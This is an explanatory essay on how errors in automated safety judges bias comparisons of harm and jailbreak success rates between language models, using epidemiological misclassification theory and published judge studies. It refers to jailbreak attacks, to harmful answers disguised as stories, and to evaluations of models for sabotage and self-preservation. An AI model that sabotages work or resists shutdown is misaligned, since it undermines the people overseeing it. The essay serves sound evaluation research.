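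Vaccine studies face the same problem, with vaccinated people in the place of the safer model. In *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023) simulated studies that compare the odds of a positive test in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Each simulated study had 10,000 people, 70% of them vaccinated, and 20% of the unvaccinated were infected. The true odds ratio was 0.1 or 0.2, meaning the vaccine was 90% or 80% effective. The test's specificity was 1.00 or 0.99, and its sensitivity was 0.925 or 0.975, either the same in both groups or different. The team ran each of the 16 resulting scenarios 1,000 times.

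Bias here is the estimated odds ratio divided by the true one, so 1 means no bias and anything higher makes the vaccine look less effective than it is. With perfect specificity and equal sensitivity in the two groups, the median bias was between 1.01 and 1.03. This small bias arises because missed cases move an odds ratio slightly toward 1, though they don't change a ratio of rates. When sensitivity differed between the groups, the median bias was 1.09 or 0.96, depending on which group had the higher sensitivity. With a specificity of 0.99, it ranged from 1.08 to 1.38 across scenarios. At 1.38, a vaccine that is 90% effective would appear to be about 86% effective.

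One percentage point of specificity caused more bias than a five-point difference in sensitivity. Infection was not rare overall, but it was rare among the vaccinated, at 2.4% when the true odds ratio was 0.1, so a false-positive rate of 1% was large by comparison. In the real data from Ontario that Eusebi and colleagues use as an illustration, only 57 of 3,874 vaccinated people tested positive. With a false-positive rate of 1%, up to 39 of those 57 could be false positives, compared with at most about 3,000 of the 51,220 positives among the unvaccinated.

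Nondifferential error leaves the relative risk unbiased only if there are no false positives. With true rates of 2% and 20%, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 in both groups, the observed rates are 2.9% and 19.8%, so a true ratio of 0.10 appears as 0.15. Eusebi and colleagues omit this condition when they say in their discussion that the relative risk, unlike the odds ratio, is unbiased whenever the error is nondifferential.

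An evaluator who cares about the ratio and can adjust the judge should therefore give up some sensitivity to avoid false alarms. Moore and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely repeat their analysis using only exact matches, which keeps specificity close to 100% but misses many deaths. With an AI judge, the equivalent is to count only the outputs it rates as harmful with the highest confidence. If the ratio rises sharply under the stricter count, false positives were probably making it too low, although the ratio would also change if the judge's sensitivity fell more on one model than on the other.

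### How high the floor is in practice

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 completions from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The completions came from many models and attack methods. Each completion's label was the majority vote of three people. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B trained for the task. The other three were small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges.

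Gao reports precision (the share of flags that are correct), recall (another name for sensitivity) and accuracy, but not the false-positive rate, which can be calculated from these three figures. For the HarmBench classifier, precision is 0.835, recall is 0.974 and accuracy is 0.901. If H completions are truly harmful, the classifier correctly flags 0.974H and misses 0.026H. A precision of 0.835 means that it also flags 0.192H harmless ones, so it makes about 0.218H mistakes in total. An accuracy of 0.901 on 596 completions means 59 mistakes, so H is about 270. The classifier therefore made 263 correct flags and 52 false alarms, missed 7 harmful completions and correctly left 274 harmless ones unflagged. These counts reproduce all three published figures. The false-positive rate is 52 out of 326, or 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 20%.

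One minus the precision is 16.5%, which is close to the false-positive rate only because this classifier happened to raise about as many flags (315) as there were harmless completions (326). The two diverge when harm is rarer. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on a model that is harmful 1% of the time, only about 6% of the flags would be correct. Anyone who assumed that 83.5% were still correct would estimate a harm rate of 14%.

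The same method recovers the other judges' counts. The last two columns below show how each judge would affect the comparison between true rates of 1% and 0.1% if its error rates stayed the same.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed ratio | Outputs needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 16.0% (52 of 326) | 1.05 | 40,000 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.648 | 12.6% (41 of 326) | 1.04 | 80,000 |
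| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.174 | 0.9% (3 of 326) | 1.16 | 71,000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.059 | 0.6% (2 of 326) | 1.08 | 440,000 |

Gao contrasts a classifier that flags too much with three prompted judges that have high precision but miss a lot of harm. Phi-3.5-mini's false-positive rate, however, places it with the classifier. Qwen2.5-7B missed 83% of the harmful completions. It preserves more of the ratio between models' harm rates than the classifier does, but it catches so little harm that an evaluator would need nearly twice as many outputs to detect a difference. Its false-positive rate is estimated from only three false positives and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.7%.

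An F of 16% is probably too high for an ordinary safety benchmark. About 45% of these completions were harmful, and many of the harmless ones were presumably responses to attacks that partly worked, which are harder to classify than flat refusals. If most harmless outputs are flat refusals, F should be much lower. Judges that report rates below 1% must have a floor below 1% on the outputs in question. But even a floor of 0.5% would reduce a tenfold ratio to 2.4, and an evaluator would need to label thousands of harmless outputs to distinguish 0.5% from 0.1% reliably.

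### Having experts review every flagged output

All false positives are in the flagged outputs, so experts can remove them by reading only those. In the example with 10,000 outputs per model, they would read about 500 flagged outputs instead of all 20,000. If they make no mistakes, they confirm 90 harmful outputs for A and 9 for B, which restores the true ratio of 10. The confirmed rates, 0.9% and 0.09%, are still a tenth too low because the experts don't read the unflagged outputs, which include the harms that the judge missed.

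Reviewing the flagged cases also corrects for unequal false-positive rates, because it removes each model's false alarms, however many there are. Brenner and Gefeller (1993), in *Use of the Positive Predictive Value to Correct for Disease Misclassification*, state that specificity may differ between the groups as long as sensitivity is the same. Their method checks a sample of each group's flagged cases to estimate precision, then uses the estimates to correct the ratio of the groups' rates. Green (1983), in *Use of predictive value to adjust relative risk estimates biased by misclassification*, had derived similar formulas for heart disease, where confirming a diagnosis can require an invasive procedure that doctors would not perform on people who seem healthy.

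In the example, the judge's precision is 31.3% on A and 4.3% on B. Multiplying the observed ratio of 1.38 by 31.3 / 4.3 gives a corrected ratio of 10. The evaluator has to estimate precision separately for each model, because pooling the flags gives a single precision of 20%, and multiplying both rates by 20% leaves the ratio at 1.38.

When harm is rare, it is better to read all the flags than to sample them. A sample of 50 of B's 209 flags would contain about two genuine harms, too few to estimate a precision of 4.3%. Even after reading every flag, counts of 90 and 9 give a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of roughly 5 to 20. The interval is wide mainly because the safer model produced so few harmful outputs, and only a larger benchmark can raise that number.

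Clinical trials use the same two-stage procedure, and the evidence there is less favourable. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, compared having central experts review every patient with having them review only the events that local doctors suspected. If the two stages err independently, a false positive has to pass both, so the combined false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates. But the procedure loses an event if either stage misses it. If the local doctors miss 20% of events and the experts miss 5% of those passed to them, the procedure misses 24%. Kahan and colleagues conclude that reviewing only suspected events typically increases bias and that trials should avoid it unless the first stage passes on almost everything.

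Their conclusion concerns differences between event rates, and they simulated rates of 50% and 41.2%. Raising the miss rate by one percentage point shrinks a measured difference as much as raising the false alarm rate by one point, but false alarms distort a ratio between rare harms far more. Suppose the experts in the example wrongly label 5% of harmless outputs and 5% of harmful ones. If they read all 20,000 outputs, their false positives would reduce the tenfold ratio to 1.16. If they read only the flagged outputs, and err independently of the judge, the ratio would be 5.1. The difference between the rates would then be 0.77 percentage points, slightly below the 0.79 from the judge alone, so the review would not help an evaluator who wanted only the expected size of the gap.

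Assuming that the experts' errors are independent of the judge's is optimistic, because outputs that mislead the judge are likely to be hard for experts too. If the experts wrongly confirmed a fifth of the judge's false alarms, the ratio would be 2.6. Requiring two experts to agree before confirming a flag would lower the remaining floor of false positives, but it would also miss some real harms. It would help most if the two experts' mistakes were unrelated.

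Expert review of flagged outputs cannot correct the bias from unequal sensitivity. The confirmed ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the judge's sensitivities, Se_A / Se_B. Suppose each model produces 10,000 outputs. A is harmful 1% of the time and the judge catches 60% of those outputs, perhaps because A's harmful answers are subtle. B is harmful 0.7% of the time and the judge catches 90%. Experts would confirm 60 harmful outputs for A and 63 for B, so A would look slightly safer. Every confirmed label would be correct, but the experts would never see the harmful outputs that the judge missed. Finding the error requires labeling a sample of the outputs that the judge did not flag.

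*Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* examined the nearly 1,500 events reported in *Efficacy of Nitric Oxide in Stroke*, a large randomised trial. It notes that adjudicators saw only what investigators had reported, so adjudication could lower the total but not raise it. The investigators also knew which treatment each patient had received and might have reported events selectively. An AI judge can be selective without knowing which model it is judging, if one model's harmful outputs are harder to recognise.

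Evaluators can reduce this risk by making the judge flag more outputs. Kahan and colleagues suggest that the first stage send experts everything except definite non-events, since the experts will remove the extra false alarms. If the judge's sensitivity is at least 0.90 on both models, the confirmed ratio can be wrong by at most about 11% in either direction, apart from chance and expert error. If it is at least 0.98 on both, the limit is about 2%. The experts would have to read about 2,100 outputs instead of 500, still only about a tenth of the total, if lowering the judge's threshold raised its sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.98 and its false-positive rate from 2% to 10%. However, a lower threshold would not catch harmful outputs that the judge scores as plainly harmless.

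## When the judge errs differently on each model

A judge that errs equally on two models shrinks the measured gap between their harm rates but, on average, keeps the models in the right order. If the judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate depends on which model wrote the output, the error is called differential, and the measured gap can be larger than the real one, vanish, or reverse.

### Two models and four judges

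Suppose model A produces harmful outputs 4% of the time and model B 2% of the time. Four judges each catch 90% of the harmful outputs from either model and differ only in how often they flag harmless ones.

| False-positive rate on A | False-positive rate on B | Observed rate for A | Observed rate for B | Difference | Ratio | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.56% | 2.78% | 1.78 points | 1.64 | Shrinks it |
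| 4% | 1% | 7.44% | 2.78% | 4.66 points | 2.68 | Inflates it |
| 1% | 2.8% | 4.56% | 4.54% | 0.02 points | 1.00 | Hides it |
| 1% | 4% | 4.56% | 5.72% | −1.16 points | 0.80 | Reverses it |

A is twice as harmful as B in every row, but an evaluator who saw only the observed rates could conclude that A is nearly three times as harmful, that the models are equally harmful, or that B is more harmful.

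With 10,000 outputs from each model, the judge in the last row correctly flags 360 of A's outputs and 180 of B's. It also wrongly flags 96 of A's and 392 of B's, so it flags 456 of A's outputs and 572 of B's in total. Its accuracy is 98.6% on A and 95.9% on B. If its developer published only the pooled figure, 97.3%, few readers would suspect that the judge had ranked the models in the wrong order.

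Collecting more outputs makes the wrong result more likely. By a normal approximation, about 88% of runs with 1,000 outputs per model would put B above A. With 10,000 per model, about 96% of runs would find a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction.

Unequal error also invalidates the significance test, which stays valid when error is equal. Suppose 2% of each model's outputs are harmful, and the judge's false-positive rate is 1% on one model and 2% on the other. The expected observed rates are 2.78% and 3.76%. A test at the 5% level should find a difference between equally harmful models in 5% of runs. Here it would find a difference in about 23% of runs with 1,000 outputs per model and about 97% with 10,000.

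### Splitting the observed difference into three parts

With separate error rates for each model, the formula for the observed rate becomes

p_A = a_A·Se_A + (1 − a_A)·F_A

p_B = a_B·Se_B + (1 − a_B)·F_B

The difference between two products equals the change in the first factor times the average of the second, plus the change in the second times the average of the first. Applying this to both terms and collecting the pieces gives

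p_A − p_B = J_avg·(a_A − a_B) + a_avg·(Se_A − Se_B) + (1 − a_avg)·(F_A − F_B)

where a_avg is the average of the two true harm rates and J_avg is the average of the judge's J on the two models. The equation is exact. Its terms are the contributions of the true gap, of unequal sensitivity and of unequal false-positive rates. If the judge errs equally, the last two terms are zero, which leaves the shrunken gap J·(a_A − a_B).

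The next table applies the equation to the judges above and to one more judge, which has a 1% false-positive rate on both models but catches 60% of A's harmful outputs and 90% of B's. All figures are percentage points.

| Judge | From the true gap | From unequal sensitivity | From unequal false positives | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error | 1.78 | 0 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Inflates the gap | 1.75 | 0 | +2.91 | 4.66 |
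| Hides the gap | 1.76 | 0 | −1.75 | 0.02 |
| Reverses the gap | 1.75 | 0 | −2.91 | −1.16 |
| Misses more of A's harm | 1.48 | −0.90 | 0 | 0.58 |

Crayton's formula gives the same totals from the judge's net error on each model. In the inflated case, the net errors are +3.44 points on A and +0.78 on B. Adding their difference of 2.66 to the true gap of 2 gives 4.66. The three-part version also separates missed harms, which an evaluator would look for among the unflagged outputs, from false alarms, which an evaluator would look for among the flagged ones.

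### Why false positives dominate when harm is rare

The equation multiplies the gap in sensitivity by the average true harm rate, and the gap in false-positive rates by the average harmless rate. For A and B, the average harm rate is 0.03 and the average harmless rate is 0.97. A false-positive rate one point higher on A than on B therefore shifts the observed difference by 0.97 points, while a sensitivity one point higher shifts it by 0.03. The sensitivity gap would have to be about 32 points to have the same effect as a one-point gap in false-positive rates.

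The rarer harm is, the more a difference between models in the judge's false positive rate matters relative to a difference in its sensitivity. At an average true harm rate of 10%, a one-point difference in false positive rate matters as much as a 9-point difference in sensitivity. At 0.5%, it matters more than any possible difference in sensitivity, since matching it would take 199 points and sensitivity can differ by at most 100. At 50%, as on some jailbreak benchmarks, a one-point difference in either matters equally.

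Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference Between Two Proportions*, reached a similar conclusion for medical screening. At reasonable and actual levels of misclassification, the false-positive rates, and particularly the difference between them, caused most of the bias in both the difference between two proportions and the odds ratio, as expected from the weights when most people tested are healthy.

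The weights give the effect of a one-point gap between models in sensitivity or false-positive rate, but not how large the gap is likely to be for a real judge. Sensitivity can easily differ by 30 points if one model's harmful answers are subtle, whereas a judge that reports harm rates below 1% cannot have false-positive rates that differ by more than about a point. For the judge that misses more of A's harm, the 30-point gap in sensitivity removes 0.90 points from the observed difference, more than a half-point gap in false-positive rates would.

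Sensitivity also matters more for the ratio. If a judge raises no false alarms, for instance because experts have checked its flags, the measured ratio equals the true ratio times Se_A / Se_B, however rare harm is. If the judge catches 60% of A's harm and 90% of B's, a true ratio of 2.0 is measured as 1.33.

### When the order reverses

Suppose A is truly the more harmful model. B's expected observed rate is higher than A's exactly when

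a_avg·(Se_B − Se_A) + (1 − a_avg)·(F_B − F_A) > J_avg·(a_A − a_B)

that is, when the judge's extra readiness to flag B outweighs what remains of the true gap.

If sensitivity is the same on both models and harm is rare, the measured order reverses once the false-positive rate on B exceeds the rate on A by roughly the sensitivity times the true gap in harm rates. In the example, that is 0.90 × 2, or about 1.8 points. With a false-positive rate of 1% on A, the exact threshold on B is 2.82%, just above the 2.8% that produced the tie. For models that are harmful 0.5% and 0.3% of the time, a difference of about 0.18 points between the false-positive rates is enough to reverse the order.

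A difference in sensitivity alone must be much larger to reverse the order of A and B. With a false-positive rate of 1% on both and a sensitivity of 0.90 on B, the judge would have to catch fewer than 45.5% of A's harmful outputs. A smaller difference is enough when the true rates are closer. If A's true rate were 4% and B's 3.8%, a judge with no false positives and a sensitivity of 0.85 on A and 0.90 on B would report 3.40% for A and 3.42% for B.

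### Equal accuracy is not equal error

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still bias the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true attack success rate, 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The expected observed rates are still different, at 46% for system A and 60% for system B.

Those figures imply that the judge's sensitivity is 0.76 on A and 0.90 on B, and that its false-positive rate is 16% on A and 30% on B. On A, it misses harm in 12% of all outputs and raises false alarms on 8%, so it understates the harm rate by 4 points. On B, it misses harm in 5% and raises false alarms on 15%, so it overstates the rate by 10 points. The judge's overall error rate is 20% on both systems and its J is 0.60 on both, so comparing either measure would not reveal the problem.

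A judge's observed harm rate depends on whether its mistakes are missed harms or false alarms, as well as on how many it makes. If the true rate is 50% and the judge is 80% accurate, the expected observed rate can be anywhere from 30%, if all the mistakes are missed harms, to 70%, if all are false alarms. Recent models have low harm rates, so even a very accurate judge can be far off relative to the true rate. With a true rate of 2% and 98% accuracy, the observed rate could be anywhere from 0% to 4%.

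Chouldechova and colleagues warn that equal AUC does not make observed harm rates comparable either. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one. It summarises how well the judge separates the two across all thresholds, but an observed rate comes from one threshold. A judge can have the same AUC on two models and still flag one more readily, as if it applied a lower threshold to that model's outputs.

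They add that jailbreak studies rarely assess judges separately for each target model, let alone report the results. One study they cite did find that two judges often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake on other models.

### How nearly equal is near enough

A judge's error rates on two models are unlikely to match exactly, so it matters how much they can differ before the usual rule of bias toward the null fails. In the example, equal error rates shrink the true gap of 2 points to 1.78. If the false-positive rate on B stays at 1% but the rate on A rises to 1.23%, the observed gap returns to 2 points. Above 1.23%, the judge exaggerates the gap, so a difference of less than a quarter of a point between the false-positive rates is enough to reverse the direction of the bias.

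To have an 80% chance of detecting that discrepancy, between false-positive rates of 1% and 1.23%, an evaluator would need reference labels on about 33,000 harmless outputs from each model. The ratio is less sensitive to such a discrepancy in this example, since the false-positive rate on A would have to reach 2.04% for the observed ratio to return to its true value of 2.0.

Nearly equal error rates can still bias a result away from the null. In *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be*, Jurek and two colleagues therefore advise epidemiologists not to rely on exact equality unless they can deduce it from the facts of the situation. Evaluators can seldom deduce that an AI judge's error rates are equal. One exception is a comparison of two copies of one model running with identical settings on different servers. The copies produce the same kinds of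 text, so the judge must err equally on both. A change that affects how the model writes removes that guarantee.

### When the direction can still be deduced

Even when a judge errs differently on two models, an evaluator can sometimes rank them by knowing which one the judge is harder on, without knowing by how much. In *Results on Differential and Dependent Measurement Error of the Exposure and the Outcome*, VanderWeele and Hernán (2012) use causal diagrams with a plus or minus sign on each arrow to work out when data with such errors still show whether an effect exists and in which direction. They extend a 1994 result by Weinberg and colleagues on when nondifferential error preserves the direction of a trend.

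The choice of model can affect the judge's verdicts in two ways. A model may produce more harmful outputs, so the judge flags more. Something about its writing may also make the judge more or less likely to flag an output at the same level of harm. If model A gets more flags than model B, and this second effect makes the judge less likely to flag A than B or makes no difference, then only a higher rate of actual harm can explain A's extra flags.

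Suppose the judge is lenient toward A, perhaps because A and the judge are the same model, meaning that it flags A's harmful outputs no more often than B's, and likewise for harmless outputs. If A still has the higher expected observed rate, and the judge is better than random on B, then A is actually the more harmful model. An evaluator could even infer from the tie in the first table that A was more harmful, if they knew that the judge flagged B's harmless outputs more often than A's and B's harmful outputs at least as often.

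This reasoning fails if the judge catches more of A's harm but raises fewer false alarms on it. The first difference raises A's measured harm rate and the second lowers it, so the evaluator needs to know how large each one is to tell which model the judge's errors favor.

*Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) shows how to use a rough idea of the size of these differences in error rates. Suppose the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on A are each at most M times the corresponding rates on B. If A were no more harmful than B, and the judge had B's error rates on both, it would flag A no more often than B. The judge's actual error rates on A can raise that flag rate by at most a factor of M. So if the expected ratio of A's flag rate to B's is above M, A is more harmful. The paper also proves that if A is at least as harmful as B,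 the true ratio of their harm rates is at least the expected ratio of their flag rates divided by M.

In the inflated comparison, the observed ratio is 2.68. If the evaluator could show that M was at most 1.5, the true ratio would be at least 1.78. But the judge's false-positive rate is four times as high on A, so this method can't rule out that the models are equally harmful.

A ranking can fail the test and still be correct. Suppose the false-positive rates are 0.04% on A and 0.01% on B. M is still 4, but the observed rates are about 3.64% and 1.81%, and false positives contribute almost nothing to the gap. The method uses ratios of error rates, so a fourfold difference between tiny rates counts as much as one between large rates.

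### Evidence from two judges and 25 models

Evaluators without reference labels sometimes compare two judges instead. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) compares two trained classifiers on 5,269,564 outputs, produced by running ten attack methods against 25 models with 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. The first is the HarmBench classifier, for which Gao's figures imply a false-positive rate of 16%. The second comes from StrongREJECT, another jailbreak benchmark, and is built on Gemma 2B, a small Google model.

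The StrongREJECT judge consistently reported lower attack success rates, which Beyer and colleagues expected because it defines a successful jailbreak more strictly. But the gap between the judges depended on the model and the attack, with discrepancies of up to 24% across models and up to 25% for specific attacks. It varied even among four models all derived from Mistral 7B. Beyer and colleagues call this model-specific bias and note that it can change how models rank.

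A varying gap does not prove unequal error by itself. If both judges used the same criterion and each had constant error rates across models, the gap between their observed rates on a model with true rate a would be

(F_1 − F_2) + a·(J_1 − J_2)

where 1 and 2 stand for the judges. This gap changes with the true rate whenever the judges differ in J. If one judge had a J of 0.8 and the other 0.5, the gap would vary by 24 points between a model that was never harmful and one that was harmful 80% of the time.

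If each judge's error rates were the same for every model, plotting one judge's harm rates against the other's would put all the models on a single rising straight line, apart from random variation. If models fall well off the line, or if the judges rank two models in opposite orders, at least one judge has error rates that differ between models, or the judges are applying different criteria. This applies to the two judges that disagreed about whether Claude Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet was easier to jailbreak.

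Even then, the judges' verdicts can't show which explanation is right, because two perfect judges with different definitions of harm can also disagree more on one model than on another. Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for these outputs. They conclude that where two classifiers disagree, at least one must disagree with the human ground truth, and probably both do. This doesn't show which classifier is wrong or how the errors are distributed across models.

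Their way of counting may also have magnified small differences between models in a judge's error rate. They had the judges score every intermediate attempt of each attack, about 70 outputs on average for each combination of model, attack and request. If one flag is enough to count an attack as successful, each further attempt is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a judge's false-positive rate per output is 0.5% on one model and 1% on another, and its errors are independent. After 70 harmless outputs per request, it would wrongly record a success for 30% of requests to the first model and 51% to the second.

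Beyer and colleagues found clearer evidence of unequal error in a comparison that had human labels. A 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues had tested o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests. Beyer and colleagues estimated, by counting pixels in a chart, that the judge flagged 12.5% of o1's responses and 21.1% of Claude's. That difference of 8.6 points is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.004). Based on the human labels, the rates were 8% and 10%, and the difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.38).

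If the judge had the same error rates on both models, it would not widen the gap between them on average. It overstated o1's rate by 4.5 points and Claude's by 11.1, and that 6.6-point difference accounts for about three quarters of the observed gap. On 313 requests, these errors amount to about 14 extra flags for o1 and 35 for Claude, which equal error rates would rarely produce by chance. Beyer and colleagues add that the 2024 paper's overall findings remain well supported, because the models were also tested on larger internal datasets.

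## Models that fail in different ways

A judge can have different error rates on two models even if it never reacts to anything about the models themselves. This happens when the judge catches some kinds of harm more reliably than others and the two models produce those kinds in different proportions. In medicine, the same problem with diagnostic tests is called the spectrum effect.

### Why a test's sensitivity depends on the patients

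In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why two tests, one for cancer and one for bacterial infection, had disappointed doctors after early optimism. Part of their answer was that a test can look better than it is when a study includes too narrow a range of sick and healthy patients. Almost any test will distinguish gravely ill patients from perfectly well ones. Mulherin and Miller (2002) proposed the name "spectrum effect" for this phenomenon in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*

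Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain the mechanism. Most conditions come in degrees, and a diagnosis means that some quantity, such as blood sugar, is above a cutoff. Every test measures that quantity with some error. A small error rarely changes the result for a patient far above the cutoff, but it easily can for one just above it. A test's sensitivity therefore depends on how many of the sick patients are close to the cutoff. In one of their simulations, 20% of people had the disease, most people's values formed a single hump, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When the sick and the healthy formed two separate humps, with the same share of people sick, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%.

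Real medical tests vary in this way too. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied cervical smear tests in 1,781 women and found that age, study setting and the result of a papillomavirus test all affected the smear's sensitivity or specificity. *Spectrum bias*, an article for general practitioners, points out that a published sensitivity is an average over the mix of cases in the study. For an AI judge, the cases are harmful outputs, and the mix differs from model to model.

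### Blatant and subtle failures

Suppose a judge catches 95% of blatant harms, such as a reply that openly gives dangerous instructions, and 50% of subtle ones, such as a reply that slips the same information into a story. It does so whichever model wrote the reply, and it raises no false alarms. Models A and B are both harmful 5% of the time. Of A's harmful outputs, 80% are blatant, and of B's, 20%. With 10,000 outputs from each model, the expected counts are:

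| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant harmful outputs | 400 | 100 |
| Subtle harmful outputs | 100 | 400 |
| Blatant outputs that the judge flags | 380 | 95 |
| Subtle outputs that the judge flags | 50 | 200 |
| All flags | 430 | 295 |
| Observed harm rate | 4.30% | 2.95% |
| Overall sensitivity | 0.86 | 0.59 |

The models are equally harmful, but A looks about one and a half times as harmful as B. With this many outputs, an ordinary significance test would find a significant difference in more than 99% of runs. If B's true rate were 7%, the judge would report 4.13%, and B would still look safer than A despite being more harmful.

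A judge's overall sensitivity on a model is the average of its sensitivities to each type of failure, weighted by each type's share of the model's failures. With two types, blatant and subtle, the judge's overall sensitivities on two models differ by the gap between the models' shares of subtle failures times the gap between the judge's sensitivities to the two types, here 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27. The difference is zero if either gap is zero, as when the judge catches half of the harms of each type or the models fail in the same proportions.

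An evaluator looking for bias might compare the judge's performance on A's and B's blatant outputs, then on their subtle ones. Neither comparison would show a difference, so the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the judge errs equally on the two models.

Harmless outputs also vary in kind. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges and found that all separated plain refusals from harmful answers well. They did much worse on what the paper calls useless affirmations, replies that agree to help but contain nothing usable. One judge gave these an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, even though its prompt told it to treat them as harmless.

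In the example, suppose the judge flags 0.1% of plain refusals and 5% of useless affirmations, and the affirmations make up 2% of A's harmless outputs and 20% of B's. The false-positive rate is then about 0.2% on A and 1.1% on B. The observed harm rates become 4.5% for A and 4.0% for B, so the two spectrum effects happen to mostly cancel. With a different judge or different models, they could just as easily reinforce each other.

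### Turning a graded score into yes or no

Many judges score outputs on a scale, and the evaluator counts those above a chosen cutoff as harmful. A cutoff can turn equal scoring errors into unequal error rates, as Katherine Flegal and two colleagues described in 1991 for measurements of exposure. With AI judges, this happens when two models' outputs differ in severity, so that one model has more outputs near the cutoff.

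Suppose severity runs from 1 to 10 and anything truly at 5 or above is harmful. The judge's score is the true severity plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5, the same for every output. Both models are harmful 5% of the time. A's harmful outputs all have a severity of 8 and its harmless ones, flat refusals, a severity of 1. B's harmful outputs have a severity of 6 and its harmless ones, which hedge and partly engage with the request, a severity of 3. The evaluator's choice of cutoff then decides which model looks worse:

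| Cutoff | Sensitivity (A and B) | False-positive rate (A and B) | Observed harm rate (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 and 0.75 | 0.4% and 9.1% | 5.3% and 12.4% |
| 6 | 0.91 and 0.50 | 0.04% and 2.3% | 4.6% and 4.7% |
| 7 | 0.75 and 0.25 | under 0.01% and 0.4% | 3.7% and 1.6% |

At the "correct" cutoff of 5, false alarms on B's hedged replies more than double its measured harm rate. At 7, the judge misses most of B's harm. A cutoff of 6 gives nearly the right answer, but only by accident.

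A judge's error rates can also differ between models because one model's outputs are less severe overall. Suppose severity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 for both models, the judge's error has a standard deviation of 1, and the true harm rates are 10% and 2%. The observed rates are then 12.6% and 3.3%. Equal error rates would have shrunk the 8-point gap, but here it grows to 9.3 points because the safer model's harmful outputs are closer to the harm threshold and its harmless ones are further from it. The ratio still shrinks, from 5 to 3.8. Usher-Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where sensitivity was lower and specificity higher in a population with less disease. An evaluator could see this pattern when comparing a model before and after training that makes its failures subtler.

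Developers publish comparisons based on cutoffs. Bloom, an automated testing tool from Anthropic, measures an "elicitation rate", the share of test conversations that score above a cutoff for some behaviour. Anthropic used it to compare 17 models from six developers on behaviours such as sabotage and self-preservation. Bloom can also report the average score, which needs no cutoff but measures something different. In the first example, A and B are harmful equally often, but A's average severity is 1.35 and B's is 3.15.

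*MHSafeEval* (2026) gives some evidence that real judges' errors cluster near the cutoff. It had a language model grade the severity of harm in 100 simulated counselling conversations, counted grades of 2 or more as harmful, and compared the results with two experts' verdicts. Between 79% and 94% of the judge's flags were correct, depending on whose verdicts served as the reference. The paper attributes the false alarms to cases on the boundary between grades 1 and 2.

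### Eight evaluators and two Llama models

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of two judges ranking the same pair of models in opposite orders, with human labels to check them. The researchers tested two Meta models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, on 520 harmful requests under each of two jailbreak attacks. They gave the 2,080 responses to eight automated evaluators. One searched for refusal phrases, three were trained classifiers, and four were prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses to the less effective attack.

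By the human labels, that attack succeeded on 22 of Llama 2's responses (4.2%) and 26 of Llama 3's (5.0%), a difference well within chance. Six of the eight evaluators also put the models within one point of each other. The other two were the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI Moderation, a content filter. The classifier made Llama 2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, and the filter made it look less than half as vulnerable. Wan and colleagues give each evaluator's misses and false alarms, from which one can work out its errors on each model:

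| | HarmBench classifier | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, Llama 2 | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Observed rate, Llama 3 | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| Sensitivity, Llama 2 | 17 of 22 (77%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |
| Sensitivity, Llama 3 | 10 of 26 (38%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| False-positive rate, Llama 2 | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 11 of 498 (2.2%) |
| False-positive rate, Llama 3 | 0 of 494 | 34 of 494 (6.9%) |

The three-part equation from the previous section splits the classifier's gap of 2.5 points into 1.8 from unequal sensitivity and 1.1 from unequal false positives, less 0.4 because Llama 3 was slightly more harmful. The classifier's lower sensitivity on Llama 3 is a spectrum effect. Of the 16 harmful Llama 3 responses it missed, 14 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. For Moderation, unequal false positives explain the whole gap. Of its 34 false positives on Llama 3,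 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

The errors were concentrated in a small set of difficult responses. All eight evaluators judged 918 of the 1,040 harmless and 10 harmful. They split on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the annotator had labelled harmful. So the evaluators agreed on most of the harmless responses but disagreed on most of the harmful ones, which determine the harm rate.

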